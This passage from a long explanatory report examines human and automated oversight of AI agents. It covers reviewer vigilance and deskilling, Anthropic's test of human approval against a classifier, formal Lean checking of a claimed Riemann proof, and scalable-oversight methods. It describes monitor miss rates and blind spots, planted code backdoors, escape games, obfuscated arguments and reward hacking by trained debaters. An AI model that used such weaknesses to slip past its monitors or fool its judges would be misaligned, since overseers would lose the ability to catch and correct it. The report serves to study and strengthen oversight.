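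Some of them probably never read the script because they were in a hurry. But they had the evidence in front of them, as the pilots did, and went by the familiar name instead. Across three commands of this type, players missed 52.5%, compared with 28.4% of other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

### Skills and awareness fade

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how operators gradually become less prepared to take over from a machine as it does more of the work. They have to step in only when something unusual happens, but without the routine work they get out of practice and know less about what the system is doing at any moment.

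Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They cite research in which software developers who supervised coding agents grew so distant from the code that they had trouble finding and fixing even simple problems.

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centers that had introduced AI software to highlight possible growths. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Before the introduction, the 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795). Afterward the rate fell to 22.4% (145 of 648), according to *Augmentation or erosion?*,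 a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. One of the researchers, Marcin Romańczyk, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result was a surprise and that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the cause.

The study was not randomized, so differences between the two groups of patients, or between seasons, could explain some of the fall. A later Norwegian trial found no loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they had the software, while they used it and after they gave it up. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before and 27.2% after, a difference well within chance. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After they gave it up, they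 did about as well as they had before getting it, adjusting for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial does not rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures, but it suggests that any typical loss is smaller than the Polish figures imply. Neither study tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the software's mistakes, the skill that oversight depends on most.

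### A test of human approval

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user by default to approve each action. The alternative is a classifier, an automated checker that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a comparison of the two, published in August.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it called a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier.

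The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier caught 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and that people blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
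| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People were a poor backup for the classifier. They caught about 15% of the commands it blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

Testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's results stayed the same. This looks like a vigilance decrement, although Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, some of the decline may reflect differences between people, since those who click quickly get through more requests. Fading attention accounts for only a small part of the failure, because testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

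The results may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, while real threats can be subtler.

Anthropic's data from real users suggest that people miss errors when they approve actions manually, but don't prove it. Users approve 97% of permission requests, which would be right if 97% were safe. The company also had an AI model grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own method, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

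The comparison's main weakness is that Anthropic doesn't report false alarms, meaning how many safe commands either side blocked in the test. A checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. The classifier clearly doesn't block everything, since the payroll company Gusto saw at least one refusal in only about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want the result, because an agent that doesn't stop for approval gets more work done. Even so, these doubts could not easily reverse a difference as large as the one between 143 and 937.

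Wauters's game helps explain why people did so badly. About 34% of the commands in the game were threats, and players knew to look for them. They still missed about a third of the threats overall, but only 11.7% of the most blatantly destructive ones. The players and commands were different from Anthropic's, so the two miss rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that many people can recognize a dangerous command if they expect one. The players' suspicion also led them to block many safe commands, including 45% of requests to clear out a folder of old build files.

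Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous. At the rates in Anthropic's test, about 86 of the dangerous actions would get past human reviewers and about 11 would get past the classifier. Having people approve every action as well as using the classifier would stop roughly one more dangerous action for every 200,000 checked, and those checks would take nearly 280 hours at five seconds each.

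The figure of 86 may overstate how well the reviewers would do, because they would mostly be well past their fiftieth request. At a detection rate of 5%, 95 of the 100 would get through.

### Approving or interrupting

Many users stop approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from before the classifier became the default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

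Anthropic interprets this as a change of method. New users approve each action, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may come from no longer approving each action, since users who do can stop the agent by refusing and have less need to interrupt. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

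Most interruptions seem to be about getting the work done. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had all the help they needed, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but Anthropic doesn't list danger among the common reasons.

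In *SWE-chat* (2026), an independent study of real coding sessions, users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, but objected to the result after about 46% of their prompts. Objecting after the agent has finished works well for code, which people can test and undo, but it doesn't help if the agent has already published a password.

Watching and interrupting is probably the better way to steer an agent that has misunderstood its task, because the mistake takes time to develop and the user knows what the result should look like. It protects less against a single dangerous command than requiring approval does, because an agent that doesn't have to wait for the user can delete a database before anyone has finished reading the command. Watching is also the kind of job in which Mackworth found that attention fades. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the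 longest have run for more than 45 minutes.

The August test had no group that watched without approving, so it can't show whether watching or approving catches more of the dangerous actions. The interruption rate can't show this either, because it doesn't measure how many errors people missed.

Users do scrutinize some requests. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. This suggests asking people to approve the plan and any irreversible actions, and letting them watch the other actions or check the results. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. At that rate, people would review 800 of the 100,000 actions in the example, and could spend several minutes on each. But software would have to pick out the 800, and nobody would review an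 irreversible action that it missed.

### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing down the attention, judgment and skill it requires. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal while assessing plans, commands and explanations that arrive faster than they can read them. They start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. Since the agent does most of the work, they also get less practice, which makes the next review harder.

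Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training could favor agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, and reviewers would then look even less closely. Their paper cites evidence for parts of this loop, such as people's preference for chatbots that agree with them, but presents the whole loop as a risk, not a measured effect.

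Their claim is well supported within a single session. Performance fell as Mackworth's volunteers kept watching and as Anthropic's testers kept approving. The evidence is weaker over months or years because the two colonoscopy studies disagree. Any lasting loss of skill would also come from doing less of the work, which isn't quite the same as overseeing it. A developer who reviewed an agent's code in the morning and wrote code unaided in the afternoon might keep both skills.

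Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize in the middle of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. Anthropic's usage data give the objection some support, since experienced users supervise differently, but it is unknown whether they also catch more errors.

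Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and records would help but not solve the problem, because an explanation can be wrong and can make people trust a bad proposal more. A tired reviewer may also not read it, as the players who approved the "analyze" script showed.

### Planted test cases

Airports in many countries already test their baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take more training.

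Planted cases can also help people find real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary images contained a T. When the researchers added 50 images with a known T and told students afterward where it was, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images, with no significant rise in false alarms.

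The benefit was narrow, though. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the more often the planted images contained one of these letters, the more they helped students find it. Eye tracking showed that planted cases drew people's gaze toward things that resembled them, without making people search more of the image. If a company planted only commands that delete files, its reviewers would probably get better at spotting deletions but might still approve an upload of passwords.

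The experiment also used many planted images. Together with the 25 real targets, the 50 planted images made up a quarter of everything the students saw. If 1 real command in 1,000 were dangerous, a company would have to add about 330 planted commands per 1,000 real ones to reach the same proportion. Adding fewer might also help, but this experiment doesn't show that.

Other results are mixed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, that remedy also raised false alarms. In a simulated breast-screening task, planted cases did no better than having two people check each image (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

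The stronger reason to plant cases is to measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Without them, a company whose reviewers approve 97% of requests can't tell whether they are checking carefully. Anthropic's August test used planted cases, and one per person was enough to reveal the problem across the group. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted case could be given a break or swapped with another reviewer.

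### Breaks, friction and practice

Breaks help people stay attentive. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest, or even a telephone call, could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second pauses every five minutes greatly reduced it. Rotating people between tasks should have a similar effect, though these experiments tested interruptions, not rotation.

But a rested reviewer still faces rare threats and a machine that is usually right. If rotation kept everyone as alert as Anthropic's testers were at the start, detection would rise from about 5% to about 17%, and about 83 of the 100 dangerous actions in the earlier example would get through instead of 95.

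Feedback on performance also helped Mackworth's volunteers, but urging them to pay attention did not. This suggests that rules that rely on warnings may not work well. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to stay alert to automation bias, according to the World Economic Forum. Training them with examples of their system's actual errors would at least show them what to look for.

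Deliberate friction means making people do extra work before they can approve. Simply making them wait is ineffective. Becker and colleagues list a forced delay among the methods that failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, along with filming people as they searched and showing them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

Changing the question made a much bigger difference. When Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in an image most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was there, the low-prevalence effect disappeared. An agent's user could similarly pick the riskiest of 20 commands instead of approving each one. But the user would pick a command from every batch, even when all 20 were safe, so someone would then have to decide whether it was dangerous. When other researchers added that yes-or-no decision to the experiment, the low-prevalence effect returned.

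Mitchell and colleagues recommend reducing automation bias by having people record their own judgment before they see the machine's, which keeps the machine's answer from anchoring theirs. This method suits a doctor reading a scan better than a developer who faces hundreds of small commands. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

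Because users dislike this friction, some turn it off when they can. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Adding friction to every action would probably lead more people to do the same. Friction is more likely to work if it applies only to plans and irreversible steps, which users already reject fairly often.

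Practice without automation is the obvious remedy for lost skills, and the World Economic Forum compares it to pilots regularly flying without the autopilot. The evidence for it is mostly indirect. The Norwegian trial ended with a long period of unaided work, in which experienced doctors averaged about 170 procedures each, so they could have regained any skill they lost early on. The result is also consistent with their having lost no skill at all. A hospital could test whether practice helps by having its doctors do some procedures without the software every month and tracking the results, which would also give them regular practice.

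## Work too difficult for a person to check

Even a rested and suspicious reviewer may be unable to tell whether a piece of work is right. This depends largely on how much easier the work is to check than to do. A finished sudoku takes about a minute to check, however long it took to solve, because anyone can see whether each row, column and box contains every digit once. A five-year business strategy has no such test, so a reviewer would need to know almost as much as its author about customers, costs and competitors. Even after five years, nobody could be sure whether a different strategy would have done better.

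This asymmetry between finding an answer and checking it is a useful way to sort the work that people hand to AI:

| Kind of work | Example | What can show that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| It comes with a mechanical proof | A theorem written in a formal language | A program that checks every step |
| A later outcome will test it | A weather forecast | The weather |
| It has neither | A five-year strategy | Somebody's judgment |

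People can judge a weather forecaster without knowing any meteorology by comparing the forecasts with the weather. Auditors can rely on this kind of statistical check if outcomes come soon and in large numbers, and if the bad ones do little harm. The method doesn't work for a decision that a company makes once and can't reverse.

A company can sometimes make a strategy easier to test by asking the AI that wrote it to predict sales for each quarter, then reconsidering the strategy if the early predictions are wrong. This would test how well the AI understands the market, but not whether a gamble planned for year four is wise.

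### A proof of 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis states that the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions.

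Alpöge published the proof without an accompanying paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the code has no comments and that a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. At five seconds a line, one person would need about 12 years of full-time work to read the code once. Yet the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day (Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

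They could do this because the proof is formal. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Each step applies a fixed rule, such as concluding B from A and "A implies B". A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step, regardless of how clever the step is or whether a person or an AI wrote it.

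The volunteers worked through four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to AI-written proofs. The guide had appeared on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog eight days before the release.

They first checked whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already contained a one-line formal statement that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Specialists had vetted it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* 16 months before the proof came out, so nobody could have shaped it to suit the proof.

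Dozens of people reported that the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. Compiling it takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to check an earlier proof of its own, which was 13 million lines long, his machine ran out of memory and he had to borrow one with 96 processor cores from the company.

The volunteers then had to check that the code proved that particular statement, since code can change how Lean interprets a familiar-looking line. They wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

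Finally, they checked the proof itself by exporting it as an inert file, so that malicious code hidden in the source could not interfere, and running several independent checkers on it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the fastest checked 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, an agent from the company that produced the proof. The agent only had to run programs that give everyone the same answer, so this overlap is not the serious weakness it would be if the verdict depended on the agent's judgment. Sutherland also published the files and instructions for repeating the checks.

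### What people still have to check

A computer can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since a sound checker will reject every attempt to prove a false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the one people care about is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check.

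In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counts about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covers the paper's main theorem, but a reader who sees that a paper comes with Lean code could easily assume that it does.

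The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was relatively easy to check, but some statements are too long for one person to check comfortably. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully.

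People also have to accept the axioms, the assumptions a proof uses without proving them. An author could cheat by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and Alpöge's theorem depends on only the three standard ones.

The checking program needs scrutiny too. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises people to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious, and even its strictest procedure assumes that the kernel has no bugs. That assumption proved false in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, that exploited a kernel bug. According to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report.

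Running several checkers helps only if they don't fail on the same proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reports that the independent checker nanoda did not share the July bug but had a different one, and that Kumar showed a single false proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference also records a case in which both the kernel and nanoda accepted a bogus proof. This is a common-cause error, like the crane missing from the plans for both Tolleson flights.

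*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the remedy, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Two such checkers accepted Alpöge's proof. Their guarantee still assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, as does most of mathematics. Breitner adds that he has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean unprompted.

None of these checks explains why the theorem is true. Three days after the release, Maier wrote that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from end to end. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide that still assumes 13 intermediate claims. Simplifying the proof has been faster than explaining it. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines, and six checkers accepted the short version.

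Someone who only wants to use the theorem doesn't need the explanation. In this case people can rely on work far beyond their ability to review, because they could agree on one line of mathematics and on the programs that checked the rest.

### Why a parcel delivery has no such proof

A proof applies to a mathematical model, and someone still has to check whether the model matches the world. Suppose engineers had proved that Amazon's software would always keep a drone within a meter of its planned route. Even if the proof were flawless, the first drone would still have hit the crane in Tolleson, because the engineers could not have deduced from axioms that the crane was there.

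"Deliver this parcel safely" also lacks an agreed formal statement. If "safely" meant only that the drone never hits anything, a drone that never took off would qualify. Mathematical tasks can be badly worded too. The documentation for one of the comparison tools, on Lean's package index Reservoir, describes a challenge whose author wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true but asks for a statement equivalent to it. A solver can submit the hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself.

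Even in software, a proof may cover only a model of the program. Amazon's cloud business uses Lean for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. According to the Lean website, engineers prove security properties of a model of Cedar and then test whether the production code behaves like the model.

Proofs could still cover parts of a delivery. A rule to hold the next drone whenever one stops sending data is precise enough to state formally, and engineers could prove that a model of the dispatch software always follows it. People would have to check the rest by reviewing the route beforehand and the outcome afterward.

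### Debate

Researchers have proposed several ways to help a weaker judge assess a stronger system's work when there is no proof or timely outcome to check it against. They call this scalable oversight. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model that people have more reason to trust.

The best-known method is debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers to a question over several rounds, and a judge picks a winner. Developers can then use the judge's decisions to train the AIs.

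Suppose two AIs debate whether a bridge design is safe. One defends the design, and the other objects that a particular beam is too weak. The defender produces its load calculation, and the critic disputes one multiplication in it. The judge can check that multiplication without being able to assess the whole bridge.

Debate therefore assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, at least when the opponent is equally skilled. Irving and colleagues expressed this idea mathematically. As *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarizes their result, a judge limited to fairly quick computation could settle any question in a class called PSPACE if both debaters played perfectly. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an astronomically long time. Mathematicians believe that this class is much larger than the set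 of questions the judge could settle alone.

Real debaters don't play perfectly, and the early experiments gave mixed results. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in a pair, with three turns of at most 100 words. Participants chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again. By design, about half of them began with a false belief about the general subject.

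| What the judges saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate, one human judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One AI arguing for one answer, one human judge | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, several human judges with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate are unlikely to be due to chance, but a single judge still ended up less than eight percentage points more accurate than random guessing, which would be right half the time. The study's 507 human judgments were also spread over five experiments, so each of these figures is based on a fairly small number of judgments.

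The middle row of the table may matter most in practice, because people usually consult one AI and read its argument for its own answer. In this experiment, that didn't help them. The AI had to argue for the false statement half the time, which is harsher than normal use, but a reviewer who suspects an AI is wrong is in much the same position.

AI judges gained less from debate than people did. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. These models started with much less room to improve than the people did, but even when Carro and colleagues had AI judges start from false beliefs, debate brought no comparable gain in most settings. This is a problem for any plan to use a weaker AI as the judge where people are too slow.

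The debaters in this study were not trained to win debates. In work that Carro and colleagues review, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematical reasoning with a weaker AI as judge. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. Reward hacking is when an AI earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. So training can make debaters both more honest and better at manipulation, and it isn't clear yet which effect would be stronger in a much more capable system.

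### Critiques

A simpler method is to have an AI critic look for errors in a finished answer. The critic names a flaw, and the judge decides whether it is real. Saunders and colleagues studied this in 2022 with models that criticized their own work to help human evaluators.

Critiques can help people check difficult work because an error is often easier to confirm than to find. One bad line in a long program may take days to find, but only minutes to confirm once someone has pointed it out. The method assumes that the critic can find the flaws that matter and has no reason to hide them. A model that criticizes its own answer may miss an error for the same reason it made it. A critic that invents plausible flaws wastes the reviewer's time and can persuade the reviewer to reject good work.

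*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests a method between critique and debate. A weaker judge sees a problem and a stronger model's answer, and decides whether the answer deserves a reward. The judge also sees a critic's argument in one condition, a single adviser's case in another, and nothing more in a third. The critic's argument helped. This setup is closer to everyday checking than the early debate experiments were, because the judge can already see everything it needs and the only difficulty is working out whether the answer is right.

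A critic probably has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues (2026), also covered in Carro's review, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better at this than the judge. A company that used a cheap, weak model to criticize a strong one's work might therefore gain little. How well automated checkers perform in daily use is a separate question.

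### Splitting the task

Another approach is to break a task into parts small enough for a person to check. In one version, which Christiano and colleagues called iterated amplification in 2018, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives those to AI assistants. The person combines the assistants' answers, and developers train a new model to imitate the result. The person then uses copies of that model as assistants on still harder questions.

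Checking difficult work in parts assumes that the work can be divided into checkable parts and that correct parts add up to a correct whole. A five-year strategy divides easily into costs, hiring, regulation and sales. But the hiring plan may be based on rapid growth and the cost plan on slow growth, and a reviewer who sees only one plan will find nothing wrong. Someone has to check how the parts fit together, which may be as hard as the original task.

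Small errors also add up. If a task has 100 parts and a reviewer judges each correctly 99% of the time, the chance of judging all 100 correctly is about 37%, assuming the mistakes are independent. At 99.9% per part, the chance rises to about 90%.

Alpöge's proof is an extreme case of a divided task. It has nearly 1.5 million declarations, so a checker that misjudged one in a million would make about 1.5 mistakes on average. Division works there because programs can check each part almost without error and the rules of logic guarantee that the parts fit together. Human reviewers make more errors, and nothing guarantees that the parts of ordinary work fit together, so dividing a task is most useful when it has a modest number of parts and a reviewer can check the important ones twice.

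### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Unlike the methods above, weak-to-strong training, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023, doesn't help the judge. A weak judge labels many examples, for example by marking pieces of code safe or unsafe. Developers then train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, hoping it will make fewer mistakes than the judge did, and test whether it does.

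That can happen if the strong model can already recognize unsafe code fairly well. Suppose the supervisor gets 20% of the labels wrong, more or less at random. No simple rule reproduces those mistakes, so the easiest pattern for the model to learn is the one behind the other 80%. But suppose the supervisor tends to approve any script with a harmless name, as the players in Wauters's game often did. A capable model can learn that simple rule too. Weak-to-strong training therefore depends on the supervisor's errors being mostly random, but the research on automation bias and rare errors suggests that people's errors often follow a pattern.

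To measure success, researchers use questions whose answers they already know. They hide the answers, train a large model on labels from a smaller one, and compare the large model's results with the hidden answers. The debate experiments likewise needed statements that Carro and colleagues knew to be true or false. Researchers can therefore test these methods only on work that people can check, and have to hope that the results carry over to more difficult work.

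### When the gap grows

All four methods become less reliable if the system becomes far more capable than its overseer. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how quickly this happens. They had AI models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to escape or deceive and the other tries to prevent it. They rated each model's skill with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11.

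For general ability, Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system were 400 points ahead of the original overseer:

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
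| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge wins an estimated 51.7% of debates, barely more than the 50% expected from flipping a coin, so the debate gives the judge almost no help. Debate has a much higher win rate than the other games mostly because random play almost never wins the others.

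These estimates already allow for help from intermediate models. The overseer can check a slightly stronger model, which then checks a stronger one, and so on up to the final system. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and five steps with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance of all succeeding. Extra steps help if the smaller gaps in strength make each step much more likely to succeed, and Engels and colleagues found that this depends on the game. Success still generally fell as the final system got stronger.

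The figures are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of older models, which were following instructions to deceive, in games much simpler than real work. The result for planted code is also less alarming than it looks. Stronger models won more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to spot than those from weaker models.

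Still, the games show that oversight is easier when extra ability helps the overseer more than the system being checked. In the debate game, judges improved with general ability while debaters gained almost nothing, so a better judge could keep up. In the code game, attackers gained more from extra ability than overseers did. A company choosing how to check its AI would do better with a method that favors the overseer as ability grows, even if another method works better with today's models.

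### Whether the judge can follow the argument

A skeptic could object that a judge who can't check the work can't check an argument about it either, and will side with whichever AI sounds more convincing.

The usual reply is that the judge doesn't have to check the whole argument, only the point on which the two sides finally disagree. In the bridge example, that was one multiplication. Carro's results partly support this, since people without expert knowledge moved toward the truth after reading two opposing cases. If they had followed whichever side argued more persuasively, and the two copies of the same model were equally persuasive, they would have been right about 50% of the time. They did better than that, but were still wrong 42% of the time.

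The mathematical guarantees solve less of the problem than they seem to. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that several formal analyses define the correct answer as whatever the human judges it to be, so the human can't be wrong. The paper instead treats the person as a fallible checker, and bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim in each round and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly.

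If those rates were 30% and 10%, a false claim would survive one round at most 40% of the time, and five independent rounds about 1% of the time. A mediocre judge could therefore reach a reliable verdict through repetition. But if a single failed check were enough to reject a claim, and every botched check counted as a failure, about 41% of true claims would also be rejected over the five rounds.

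The figure of 1% also depends on the judge making independent mistakes. A judge who is too easily impressed by technical language will be impressed in every round, and a capable debater may notice and exploit this. Carro and colleagues cite Voudouris and colleagues (2026), who suggest using a varied jury, whose members are less likely to share a weakness. Their own results partly support this. In panels of similar judges, a minority that started with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected itself, but in diverse panels the pattern reversed.

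The reply also fails if the dispute never narrows to a point that the judge can check. A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and tangled that even an equally capable opponent can't find the faulty step, despite knowing that something is wrong. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) have proposed a form of debate meant to reduce the problem, but their work is theoretical.

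Debate would narrow only part of a dispute over a five-year strategy. An opposing AI could show the judge that the plan counts the same revenue twice, or that a survey doesn't contain the figure attributed to it. But if the strategy depends on whether a competitor will cut its prices in year three, the judge can't look up the answer and has to choose between two well-argued guesses.

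## Using AI to check AI

Debate and critique help with work that is too difficult for a person to judge. Most of an AI agent's actions are easier to judge, but there are too many for anyone to read. A company can instead have an automated monitor, usually another AI model, check each action before the agent takes it. The monitor scores how risky the action is, then allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person.

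A monitor's miss rate is the share of bad actions it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of good actions it flags. Lowering one usually raises the other, as when a company changes the score at which the monitor blocks an action.

### The monitor in Claude Code

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes an AI monitor for the company's coding agent. Users were accepting 93% of the agent's permission requests, and some had turned the requests off, which left nothing to check the agent. Anthropic built the monitor mainly for the users who had turned them off.

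Many actions never reach the AI classifier. Those that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. So do edits to files inside the user's project, because the user can review and undo them later. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier, which has two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it would block the action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.

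| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", but it is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

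The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. This keeps a persuasive agent, or hostile text on a web page, from influencing the verdict. But it also withholds useful information. If the agent cancels a job by its number, for example, the classifier can't tell where the number came from.

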